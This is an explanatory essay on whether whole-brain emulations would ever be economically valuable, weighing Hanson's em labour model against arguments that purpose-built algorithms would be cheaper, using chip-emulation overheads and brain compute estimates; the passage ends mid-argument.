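# Would whole-brain emulation ever be economically valuable?

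## What is a whole-brain emulation, and why would anyone expect it to do paid work?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour by simulating its parts. If asked a question, it should answer as the original person would have. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. Science fiction has long used the idea under the name "uploading", and the standard technical account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote after a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where both were researchers. The workshop did not cover economics. The claim that emulations would do paid work, and in time most of it, comes mainly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who set it out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and has developed it since.

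Engineers use the word "emulator" for a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one, so that the old machine's software runs on it unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the word a precise sense for brains. Describe a system by its state *x* at time *t*, a rule *f* that turns the present state and the inputs *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into outputs *O*:

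*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also *f*, except that the states may be labelled differently. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will track one exactly for long. A workable standard is that the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

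*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

An employer pays the same for outputs whether *f* or a quite different rule produced them. An emulation therefore meets a stricter standard than most paid work requires, and someone has to pay the extra cost of meeting that standard. Hanson's case assumes that for a long time nobody will know another way to get the outputs.

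### A scan, a set of models and a computer

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) says an emulation requires a scan of one brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, a good model of each type of brain cell, and a lot of fast, parallel computing.

The scan has to capture every neuron and every connection. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres or less across, and the Oxford workshop settled on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Present methods achieve this only in dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one, and software then traces the cells from section to section. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

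A cell model is a rule like *f* for a single kind of cell. It takes the cell's incoming signals and internal state and gives whether the cell fires and how its state changes. Some of those changes are plasticity, the strengthening, weakening, growth and loss of connections by which a brain learns and remembers. Dead tissue helps least with cell models, because it shows where the connections run but little about how they act. Sandberg and Bostrom named scanning, interpreting the scan and running the model as the three main capabilities. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently and count recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, since modellers need those recordings to set the numbers in their equations and to check the result.

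The computer must hold the state of the whole network, update it at a useful speed, and give the model a body and surroundings, real or virtual. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad.

How much computing this takes depends on how finely the model describes the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. At the coarsest, each function of the brain is a module in a program. At a slightly finer level, a single number represents the average activity of a whole population of neurons. The fourth level follows individual neurons and their spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which they signal. The fifth adds the electrical state of the cell membrane and the channels through which ions pass, usually by dividing each neuron into compartments. The sixth adds the concentrations of transmitters and metabolic chemicals. The remaining levels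 add proteins and gene expression, the structure and location of protein complexes, single molecules, and finally quantum interactions. A finer model needs far more data and computing than a coarse one, but its builder needs to know far less about what each piece of tissue is for.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought emulation would require levels four to six. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations might have to include protein complexes. There has been little progress on the question since. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider which biological details a faithful emulation needs to be a central unresolved question, and their candidates include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the direct electrical junctions between neurons.

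### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

Whole-brain emulation is attractive because engineers could reproduce a mind without understanding how it works. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared two ways of getting an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or write an emulator for the old machine and run the old program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the machine but not the program. Brain cells correspond to the machine, and a person's memories, skills and habits correspond to the program. Hanson expected programming a mind from scratch, which corresponds to rewriting the program, to be very hard.

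Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the first kind of knowledge. For example, if rhythms running across the brain bind separate perceptions together, a model with the right cells and wiring will produce those rhythms whether or not its builders were looking for them.

They also acknowledge that the argument assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some scale a modeller can average away everything smaller without changing what happens above. Computers have this property, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore the electric currents beneath them. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains resemble them in this respect, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. Builders also need some theory to decide which data to collect, and enough knowledge of higher-level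 phenomena to recognise a model that works. The software comparison makes this look a little easier than it is, because a programmer writing an emulator can usually get the old machine's manual, while neuroscientists have to work out how the brain operates by studying specimens.

Researchers are still working with small animals and simplified models. By September 2026 they had released a connectome of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. But as Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "we have not uploaded flies". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists the components he thinks any emulation must have, including plasticity, and finds no existing model that has them all.

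### Hanson's labour market

If emulation arrives before anyone can program a machine to do what people do, human labour will still be the most valuable thing in the economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson noted that wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and he described human time and attention as the economy's one permanent shortage. A skilled worker takes decades to raise and train, while factories make machines quickly, and an emulation would be a skilled worker that a factory could make.

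His 1994 essay uses the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having a double, and she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt, with a lender buying its hardware and taking repayment from its earnings. More copies can be made on the same terms until the supply of contract lawyers has pushed the wage down close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to take part. A few willing ones would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to fix wages among themselves, and their copies would come to make up most of the profession. If no upload knows a trade, one can borrow money to learn it and then be copied.

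Copying also changes what training costs. Hanson told io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that one could train a single emulation as a good lawyer "and then make a billion copies who are all good lawyers". In the same interview he gave a rule for where wages would settle. Written for an hour of work, it is

*w* = *h* + *T* / (*N* × *L*) + *p*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for that hour, *T* the cost of training one emulation for the job, *N* the number of trained copies, *L* the hours each copy works, and *p* whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates competing for the job. Take an invented case in which training costs $1 million and each copy works 10,000 hours. With one copy, training adds $100 to every hour. With a thousand copies it adds ten cents. The cost of making the emulation in the first place shrinks in the same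 way. Hanson's guess in 2008 was many billions of dollars for the first machine, millions for the first copy and perhaps thousands or less for the millionth.

Copying an emulation does not reduce *h*, because every copy needs its own hardware for as long as it runs. The price of emulated labour therefore ends up near the price of the hardware. In *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for "emulation"), Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of a thousand different people are competing for jobs. Biological people could not live on such wages. They would depend on owning land, shares or the hardware itself, all of which would gain value quickly in an economy that could manufacture its workers.

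Others share Hanson's basic expectation. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, attributes to many scientists the view that emulations will eventually be able to replace human labour in almost every niche. The details of Hanson's account have drawn more criticism. He infers what emulations would be like from what people are like, but he also expects firms to copy only a few hundred or a thousand people, chosen for productivity. An economist writing for Econlib (2016) asked why firms would not then copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, and concluded that Hanson overstated the gap between a world of emulations and a world of AI in general. The objection has some force against the labour case in particular, because the more employers select for output alone, the less there is about the resulting worker that required copying a human.

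### Three reasons to want one

Paid work is only one use for an emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom's list of reasons begins with research. Neuroscientists could experiment on an emulated brain, and clinicians could test treatments on it before trying them on patients. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, compares this to aircraft simulation, which has not replaced wind tunnels. He expects models to help choose which neurons or brain areas a treatment should target, but he expects physical drug trials to follow. Some people would also want an emulation of themselves as a back-up or a way of outliving their bodies. Cannell (2023), in *The Economic Parity Challenge*, a talk at a workshop on emulation, named this wish and the prospect of uploaded workers as the two main motives for pursuing emulation.

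The three kinds of value require different machines, as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap shows by ranking levels of success in emulation. The lower levels include models that show the basic activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking, and models with the full behaviour and learning capacity of a species. A higher level is the emulation of a recognisable individual. Beyond that, the roadmap distinguishes an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing every task in some normally human job, from one that is conscious and from one that counts as the same person continuing to live.

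Much research needs only the lower levels of emulation, or a model of part of a brain. An employer needs an emulation that can do the job and may not care whether it really is the person it copies. For a customer who hopes to survive death, that is almost the only question that matters. Buyers also differ in whether they need plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. That could be enough for a laboratory studying how the brain processes a flash of light, but a law firm would need a lawyer who can remember the client throughout a meeting.

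The buyers also have different alternatives. Someone who wants a contract drafted can use a human lawyer, an emulated lawyer or a program, and will probably choose the cheapest one that does the job properly. Someone who wants their own mind to continue doesn't have that range of options.

### When an hour of emulated work pays

For labour the test is simple to state. Let *v* be the value of what an emulation produces in an hour of work. Running it pays if

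*v* ≥ *h*

with a small addition for each copy's share of the scanning and training. The price at which the two sides are equal is the break-even price. An emulation that costs $50 an hour to run is worth running for a $60 job and a waste of hardware on a $40 one.

Two features of Hanson's scenario, rest and speed, affect how to count *h*. An emulation that works for eight hours and then relaxes for sixteen occupies its hardware for three hours per hour of work, unless its owner slows it down or switches it off while it rests. Hanson therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. They start fresh, finish a task, and then end or retire to a very slow and cheap existence. He puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy learned on the job is lost. Hanson also assumes that hardware cost rises in proportion to speed over a very wide range, so an emulation running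 twice as fast costs twice as much per hour of clock time and does twice the work. Speed therefore doesn't affect the break-even condition, though a fast emulation may win a race or meet a deadline.

Today's hardware is far too expensive to meet the condition. The same 2026 essay estimates the rent at about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a senior professional. But hardware prices fall over time, and Hanson's forecast is about a time when they have fallen far enough.

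The value of an hour's output, *v*, also changes, because a buyer will pay no more for it than the same output costs elsewhere. At first the alternative is a human worker, so *v* is roughly a human wage. As copies multiply, the alternative becomes another copy, and competition lowers *v* towards *h*, so most of the gain goes to customers and hardware owners. If purpose-built AI, meaning systems written or trained to do tasks without copying any particular brain, learns to do the same work for less, *v* falls to the price of the AI. That price may be below *h*, in which case nobody would run an emulation for wages. Cannell therefore set a much harder test than beating a human salary. The total cost of emulation, from scanning to running, must be no higher than the cost of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

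Emulations might therefore be valuable when they first appear and worthless as labour some time later. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, or once people understood brains well enough to rearrange them substantially. The period that gives *The Age of Em* its title begins when emulations become cheap enough to displace people from almost all jobs, and ends when the economy changes again into something Hanson does not claim to foresee. To give the period any length, the book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Extrapolating from earlier economic eras, Hanson suggests that the period might last only a year or two. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which he thinks typical, would experience one or two thousand years in that time.

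On Hanson's own account, emulations have labour value only from when *h* falls below human wages until purpose-built AI does the work for less than *h*. If AI can already do the work for less than *h* before *h* falls below wages, that period never begins, and funding for the technology would have to come from research and personal demand alone.

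## Why would a dedicated algorithm beat a simulated brain?

Sceptics of Hanson's scenario think some other way of getting work done will always be cheaper than emulation. Their objection concerns the computing that an emulation uses while it works, so it would stand even if scans were free and the emulation were perfect.

The argument is that a dedicated algorithm can do the same work for less money. A simulation computes the state of every part it models at every moment, including parts that make no difference to the job. The way a brain computes is also a poor fit for a chip. Billions of brain cells act at once and store their connection strengths where they use them, while a chip does fewer things at a time, does them very fast, and fetches much of its data from separate memory. A program written or trained for the job, and fitted to the chip that runs it, avoids both problems. Buyers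 who can get the same work from either will choose the cheaper one.

The extra computing is the emulation overhead. Suppose a piece of work involves *E* small events in the original machine, a chip needs *c* operations to simulate each event, and a direct program needs *D* operations to do the same work. The overhead is

*k* = (*E* × *c*) / *D*

If *k* is 1,000, an emulation that costs *h* an hour to run competes with a program that costs *h*/1,000. Cheaper chips do not change this ratio, since they cut both costs in the same proportion. They would help the emulation compete only once computing was so cheap that both costs were negligible compared with the rest of the price of the job.

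An emulation is itself a program, so the most efficient possible program for a job cannot need more computing resources than the emulation does. The disagreement is about how large *k* is and whether anyone can find the more efficient program.

### One old chip at several levels of detail

The MOS 6502 is a processor from the 1970s with about 3,500 transistors and a clock speed of 1 or 2 MHz. It ran the Apple II, and a close relative ran the Commodore 64. Hobbyists have reproduced it at almost every level of detail and published how fast their versions run, so it is a good source of actual values of *k*.

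The most detailed version came from the Visual6502 project, which opened the chip's casing, photographed its layers, traced every transistor and wire, and ran the resulting circuit as a simulation. Whole-brain emulation would apply a similar procedure to a brain.

Simulating a chip transistor by transistor is slow because the program must work through changes that spread in parallel in the real chip (Wojtowicz, 2015, *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*). Whenever the clock signal changes, the program takes each affected wire, finds the other wires connected to it through open transistors, and works out whether the group is at high or low voltage. Any change may switch more transistors, so the program repeats this until the circuit settles, which takes 10 to 18 rounds. On a 2.6 GHz desktop computer, Wojtowicz's starting version ran at about 900 clock cycles a second,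 and a leaner version reached 3,200 to 3,500. *perfect6502* (Steil, 2020), a version in the faster language C, reaches a thirtieth of the speed of a 1 MHz chip on a high-end processor of 2020.

An ordinary emulator works at the level of instructions rather than transistors. It reads each instruction in the old program, such as "add these two numbers", and does the equivalent on the new chip. MicroCore Labs' *MCL64* (2021) describes an emulator board that replaces a Commodore 64's processor. Switching on the board's acceleration cut a test program's running time from 8.75 seconds to about 0.12 seconds, making it about 75 times faster. A related board in MicroCore Labs' *World's Fastest VIC-20* (2021) runs on a 600 MHz microcontroller. If the Commodore 64 board has the same clock speed, it uses about eight of its own cycles to emulate each cycle of the original processor.

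Programmers can go further and translate the old program into the new chip's own instructions. *beebjit*, an emulator of the BBC Micro by scarybeasts, translates blocks of code as it reaches them. In some tests it emulates a 2 MHz 6502 chip at an effective speed of well over 10 GHz, though about 3 GHz is more typical for a game at full accuracy. *cbmbasic*, by Michael Steil and James Abbatiello, translates all of Commodore's BASIC language in advance. On a 1 GHz processor, it runs about 1,000 times as fast as the original chip.

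| How the program reproduces the 6502 | Speed compared with the original | New chip's cycles per original cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Every transistor, in Java | 1/300 | about 780,000 |
| Every transistor, in C | 1/30 | about 120,000 |
| One instruction at a time | 75 times | about 8 |
| Blocks translated while running | 1,500 to over 5,000 times | about 1.3 to under 0.4 |
| Whole program translated in advance | 1,000 times | about 1 |

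The last column assumes a 4 GHz processor for the C simulation and the BBC Micro emulator. Steil used the same BASIC in both of his projects, so they can be compared directly. The original chip takes 0.05 seconds to start BASIC and show its "READY" prompt, and the transistor simulation takes about 1.5 seconds. At its quoted speed, the translated version would take 50 millionths of a second, on a slower computer.

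Simulating the chip's instructions instead of its transistors cuts the computation by a factor of about 15,000, and translating the program cuts it by perhaps another factor of ten. Neither step required anyone to know how BASIC works inside. As Steil points out, the translated version is a recompiled copy of the original program, not a rewrite. Its makers needed to know the chip's instruction set and little else. The example therefore supports the sceptics' case against simulating parts, but it also shows that engineers can make a program run efficiently on new hardware without understanding it, if they know the right layer to copy.

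A dedicated algorithm can save more computation than any translation of the original program, because it can change the method. A BASIC program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million performs a million additions, however fast each one is. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. There is no general rule for the size of such savings, which range from nothing, for tasks with no shortcut, to more than decades of progress in chips would provide.

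Hardware that resembles the original also reduces the overhead. NESdev Wiki's *6502* describes an engineer loading the traced circuit onto an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable wiring. With a clock of about 50 MHz, the FPGA ran the 6502 at its full speed of 1 MHz, because the simulated parts could act in parallel as the real ones do. Ordinary software ran the same design at about 4 kHz, some 250 times slower. So *c* depends on the chip running the simulation as well as on the thing simulated, though how far brain-like chips could do the same for an emulation is a separate question about cost.

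### What the extra detail buys

Emulating a games console accurately can take far more computing than emulating it well enough to play its games. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, emulators in the 1990s could play Nintendo and Super Nintendo games on computers running at 25 MHz, while an accurate emulator may need up to 3 GHz, or 120 times as much. In the opening of a *Zelda* game, for example, the extra computing corrects a fault that most players would never notice, in which some spinning triangles stop too soon because the emulated processor runs over 40 per cent too fast.

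Simulating a whole console at the transistor level takes far more computation still. AprVisual (2026) simulates the original Nintendo Entertainment System as about 26,800 transistors. On one core of a desktop processor, it simulates about 136,000 half-cycles of the console's master clock per second. The real console runs nearly 43 million per second, according to AprVisual, so the simulation is over 300 times too slow and takes about five seconds to draw one frame. A 25 MHz machine from the 1990s could play the same games at full speed.

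Sometimes, though, a detail that looks irrelevant turns out to matter, and programmers usually discover this by breaking something. When MicroCore Labs accelerated the regions of memory that hold the VIC-20's system software and video, the computer stopped producing a picture. Limiting the acceleration to safe regions gave a gain of only about 15 per cent. Similarly, Wojtowicz notes that old programs that exploit undocumented behaviour or exact timing need special handling in an instruction-level emulator.

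An employer could tolerate many errors like the spinning triangle in an emulated worker. Leaving detail out of a brain is dangerous because it could cause an error like the lost picture, where the system depended on a timing relationship that nobody had thought important. A dedicated algorithm does not carry this risk in the same form, because it has no original to stay faithful to. Its makers only need to test whether it does the job. They can do this even when they start from an existing program. For example, *Zelda3*, a rewrite of a Super Nintendo game in 70,000 to 80,000 lines of C, can run the original machine code alongside its own and compare the contents of memory after every frame.

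### Legacy code and alien flying

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his work on digital contracts and currency, gave the economic version of the argument. He observed that computers had been taking over mental work in pieces for more than a century, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each machine did one operation very well and was useless for most others. Szabo expected the rest of human work to go the same way, so that by the time a general artificial mind arrived, human-like or not, specialised programs would already do each of its possible jobs better. His evidence was the long history of gains from the division of labour and programmers' experience that an algorithm fitted to a problem usually outperforms a general one. He also doubted that uploads were feasible at all, since they might require simulating chemistry.

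Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering that future technologies could cause, argues that simulating a physical process usually takes more matter and energy than the process itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he also predicts, much as Szabo does, that AI will pass human performance in many narrow fields, one after another, before it does so in all of them.

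Tomasik's rule has exceptions, as his "usually" allows. A message in the mailing-list thread *RE: Minds, Machines, and the Multiverse* notes that a computer can represent a chemical bond using less energy than the bond itself involves, at least if the representation is crude enough. But simulating that simulation only uses more energy, so the most energy-efficient way to simulate anything is a specialised program running directly on physical hardware. An emulated person who works through a spreadsheet by simulated thought is one layer further from the chip than the spreadsheet program is.

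In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of WIRED, disputes an assumption behind uploading. He grants that any computer could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, but in practice both are scarce. He argues that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, so a complete simulation of a cell would be slower than the cell. He concludes that very human-like thought can run in real time only on very human-like tissue, and that the closer the tissue comes to a real brain, the more sense it makes to have a child instead.

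That conclusion doesn't hold for all machines. An Intel processor has a very different design from a 6502, yet it runs the old chip's programs thousands of times faster than the chip did. It can do this because it doesn't simulate the 6502's transistors, which is Kelly's other point. The cost of a brain emulation therefore depends on how much of the brain its builders can leave out while preserving the person's ability to work, and nobody knows how much that is.

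Kelly also uses the familiar comparison with flight. Birds showed that flight was possible, but engineers achieved it with fixed wings and propellers, a combination unknown in nature that he calls "alien flying". They did not have to model a feather or a wing muscle first. In much of the history of engineering, people have similarly worked out what produced the effect they wanted and then produced it with the materials they had. Cars do not reproduce the biology of horses, for example, and sonar does not reproduce that of bats.

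The comparison with aircraft and birds works best when people can specify what they want. An aircraft has to carry a certain weight a certain distance, and anyone can check whether it did. It is harder to write down what an experienced nurse or manager does all day. A dedicated algorithm would also be no use to people who want their own minds to continue, just as an aircraft would be no use to a buyer who wanted a bird and not just flight.

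The most recent version comes from Mikhail Belkin, a machine-learning researcher. *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026) starts from a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes in which copies of an uploaded man drive vehicles, write reports and translate languages. Belkin observes that existing AI already matches or exceeds the fictional uploads at many of these tasks, and he thinks there is unlikely ever to be economic demand for what simulated brains can do. A simulated brain carries the "legacy code" of evolution. Natural selection favoured brains for keeping their owners alive, not for writing software. Using a simulated brain to write software, he argues, makes "no more sense than using human brains to perform long division".

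Belkin's argument has an advantage over Szabo's and Kelly's, because both of them expected the winning machines to be narrow. Kelly wrote in 2017 that a general-purpose mind could not do as well as specialised ones. In 2026 a single AI model often drafts a report, translates it and writes the code behind it. In Belkin's account, crude methods much like those of 2000 produced these abilities from large amounts of data and computing. Engineers did not design them one at a time. The forecast of a market full of narrow specialists was therefore wrong in an important respect, but this does not strengthen the case for emulations, because the general-purpose system that replaced the specialists is not a simulated brain either.

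### How much computing the brain's work needs

We can measure *k* for the 6502, but we can only estimate it for brains. The estimate requires two numbers: the computing power needed to simulate the tissue and the computing power needed to do what the tissue does. Both are usually given in FLOP/s, where 1 FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation per second on numbers that can have decimal places.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used the retina to estimate how much computing power a program would need to match the brain's abilities. The retina detects edges and motion, as computer-vision programs do, and he judged that a program would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match it. He multiplied this by 75,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's, and rounded the result to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converts this to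 roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several estimation methods in a 2020 report. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

For the tissue, Grace uses the figures that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for the three levels of detail their workshop considered most plausible. Dividing them by the task estimates gives a rough value of *k*:

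| What the emulation models | FLOP/s | *k* with Moravec's estimate | *k* with Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of the cell | 10²² | about 300 million | 10 million |
| Chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | about 300 billion | 10 billion |

An emulation would use a thousand times as much computing as the direct program in Carlsmith's central case, even at the least demanding of the three levels.

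These ratios are much less certain than the ones for the 6502. Moravec extrapolated from one thin sheet of tissue to the whole brain, and Carlsmith's range includes requirements a million times larger than his central figure. If the brain's work needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the simplest emulation would have no overhead. The ratio could not fall below one, however, because if an emulation did the work with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the work could not require more than that.

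Physics also gives reason to think that the most detailed simulations do far more arithmetic than the brain does. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A brain running on 10 to 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 3 to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A simulation at 10²⁵ FLOP/s would perform more than a thousand operations for each bit erased. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert, a physicist, sees this as a strong concern for anyone who thinks replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10²² FLOP/s. He also expects the heat limit to overestimate the brain's computing substantially, since a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. The rest of a chemical simulation's work would be modelling how the cell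 stays alive and moves signals, which a chip does in its own way.

### Does a brain have a layer to copy?

Emulating the 6502 processor took little computation once programmers reproduced its instructions and ignored its transistors. Brain emulation could become efficient in the same way only if brains have something like an instruction set. After hearing Hanson describe uploading on the podcast EconTalk, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee argued that they don't.

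Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that computers can be emulated exactly because people designed them to a specification that lists which details matter. A programmer who reproduces those details can ignore everything else and get identical behaviour for as long as the emulator runs. Nobody designed the brain, so no such list exists. Modellers have to guess which details count, and Lee expected small errors in each model neuron to grow into large errors in the whole, as they do in weather forecasts. He saw no reason to think that models of neurons would ever be accurate or efficient enough to serve as the building blocks of a simulated brain.

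Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* quotes at length Hanson's reply that a brain is a signal processor, and that a signal processor has far fewer important variables than physical ones. An engineer has to identify those variables and reproduce how each part of the system turns inputs into outputs. Hanson's example was the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. The devices do not reproduce the physics of the ear, and a wearer can probably tell the difference, but they perform most of the same practical functions.

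Lee answered that no one had made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for over a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a new device to do it. He is right, and the example supports the case for dedicated algorithms. An artificial ear replaces an organ at low cost because its makers understood what the organ does and didn't need to copy its tissue. The old computer chip is a better example for Hanson's claim that emulators can skip that understanding.

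Lee's critics had the stronger argument about the weather. Several readers of his first post objected that he had confused predicting a system with reproducing its kind of behaviour. A weather model cannot predict where it will rain in a month, but it can produce storms that behave like real ones. Similarly, an employer needs an emulated accountant to be as good at accounting as the original, not to have the same thoughts at the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard also allows such differences, because it requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

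Lee used protein folding as his example instead of the weather. Biologists knew the sequence of building blocks in a protein and the chemistry by which they interact, but working out the shape into which the chain folds belonged to a class of problems whose hardest cases are too difficult for any computer. Lee thought even the most powerful machines were unlikely to predict the shape from an arbitrary sequence within our lifetimes. He was proved wrong about a decade later, when AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of a great many proteins with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and went almost directly from sequence to shape. It did this without simulating the physics of folding, and it outperformed such simulations by a very wide margin.

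The exchange leaves open whether the brain has a layer to copy, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom's condition of scale separation requires: modellers must be able to average away everything below some level. If they can, the overhead might be modest. If they can't, an emulation needs fine detail everywhere and *k* is enormous. Hanson's argument also has trouble with the intermediate case, in which neuroscientists find a description of the brain that takes little computation to run, but only by working out what its circuits are for. They could then use the same knowledge to write programs that perform those functions directly, without copying anybody.

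### If brains are efficient, are emulations?

The overhead argument seems to depend on the brain being an inefficient way to think, which Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* disputes. Cannell argues that the brain, which runs on about 10 watts, is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for a computer of its size and type. He bases this on the energy needed to move signals along the brain's wiring and to perform the small multiplications at its connections. He also thinks the brain is efficient despite its slowness, because its neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, but each step draws on an enormous memory stored where the computing happens.

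If Cannell is right, "legacy code" is a poor description of the brain's hardware, but a copy of the brain might still be inefficient on other hardware. An artificial network the size of a brain would store about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. If the memory were about 3 centimetres from the processor, reading all of them once would take about 3,000 joules, by Cannell's estimate of the energy needed to move a bit. Reading them a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 30,000 times the brain's power. A brain uses far less because it keeps connection strengths in the connections themselves and sends only each cell's output over such distances.

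Memory is a further problem. A 2021 graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI, could do enough arithmetic to run such a network at low brain speeds but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Cannell concludes that it would take about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies at once. That spreads the expense, but he still expects each copy to use far more energy than a brain because of the data moving between memory and processor. His estimate is for a simple network with one number per connection. An emulation that tracked the electrical state of each cell would have to store and move more data.

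Cannell does describe hardware that would avoid this traffic by putting memory and computing in the same devices, as in a brain. At brain speed it would use about 10 watts. Running it a thousand times faster, the typical speed in Hanson's scenario, would raise that to about 10 kilowatts, and the heat to be removed from a brain-sized machine would rise in proportion. But if such hardware existed, purpose-built AI could use it too. Cannell concludes that efficient AI will come to resemble brains in its structure and training. That supports borrowing the brain's principles, but it gives an employer no reason to want a particular person's memories.

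Others think Cannell overestimates the brain's efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, only for erasing one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that signalling without energy loss is possible in principle but considers the known methods, such as superconducting wires, impractical for the short connections inside a chip. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to use the limit set by physics or the one set by wires that engineers can make. The physicist Jess Riedel sides with the critics on the physical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he points out that the nerves that tell a leg to kick burn far more energy than the information in the signal requires, and he thinks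 it very unlikely that the brain's computing comes near Landauer's limit.

This dispute matters less for the price of emulated labour than it seems. If the brain is close to the limit, most of its advantage comes from its physical construction, so an emulation on ordinary chips loses that advantage. Other designs have plenty of room to do better if the brain is far from the limit.

### Why general minds evolved at all

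In an online debate, one of Szabo's critics asked why human intelligence evolved if specialised algorithms are so much better than general ones. By that logic, specialists should already have filled every niche that people now occupy. The critic suggested that specialised algorithms may well be more efficient where they exist, but that they are hard for both evolution and engineers to invent. Often nobody has one for the task, so a general mind that can learn it is the best thing available.

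Szabo replied that his evidence from economics and computer science outweighed speculation about machines that did not exist, though he said he was far from highly confident. His reply does not fully answer the objection. The evidence that specialised algorithms outperform general ones comes from problems for which people have already found a specialised algorithm, so we can infer little from it about jobs that still lack one.

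An animal has one brain for life and cannot exchange it when food runs short or the climate changes, so evolution favoured brains flexible enough to cope with such changes. A firm can rent one program for its accounts and another for its deliveries, and replace either when its needs change. The success of human beings is therefore weaker evidence that general minds would succeed in a labour market, though this argument doesn't apply to tasks that no available program can do.

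Hanson's case rests on the critic's point that employers cannot buy a program nobody has found. Even with an overhead of 30,000, an emulation would be worth running for a sufficiently valuable job if the only alternative were a human who charged more than the emulation cost to run.

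## Is human-level thinking too hard to program directly?

An efficient program can undercut an emulation only if someone works out how to write it. Programmers have known for decades how to make a computer sort a list or calculate a payroll, but for most of that time nobody could make one run a meeting, calm an angry customer or notice that a plan had stopped making sense. If that had stayed true while scanners, cell models and chips improved, an inefficient emulation of a person would have been the only alternative to hiring someone for such work.

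We can add the cost of finding the program to the comparison. Let *S* be that cost, and *M* the hours of work the program does before something better replaces it. If an emulation costs *h* an hour to run and has an overhead of *k*, it is the cheaper option when

*h* < *h*/*k* + *S*/*M*

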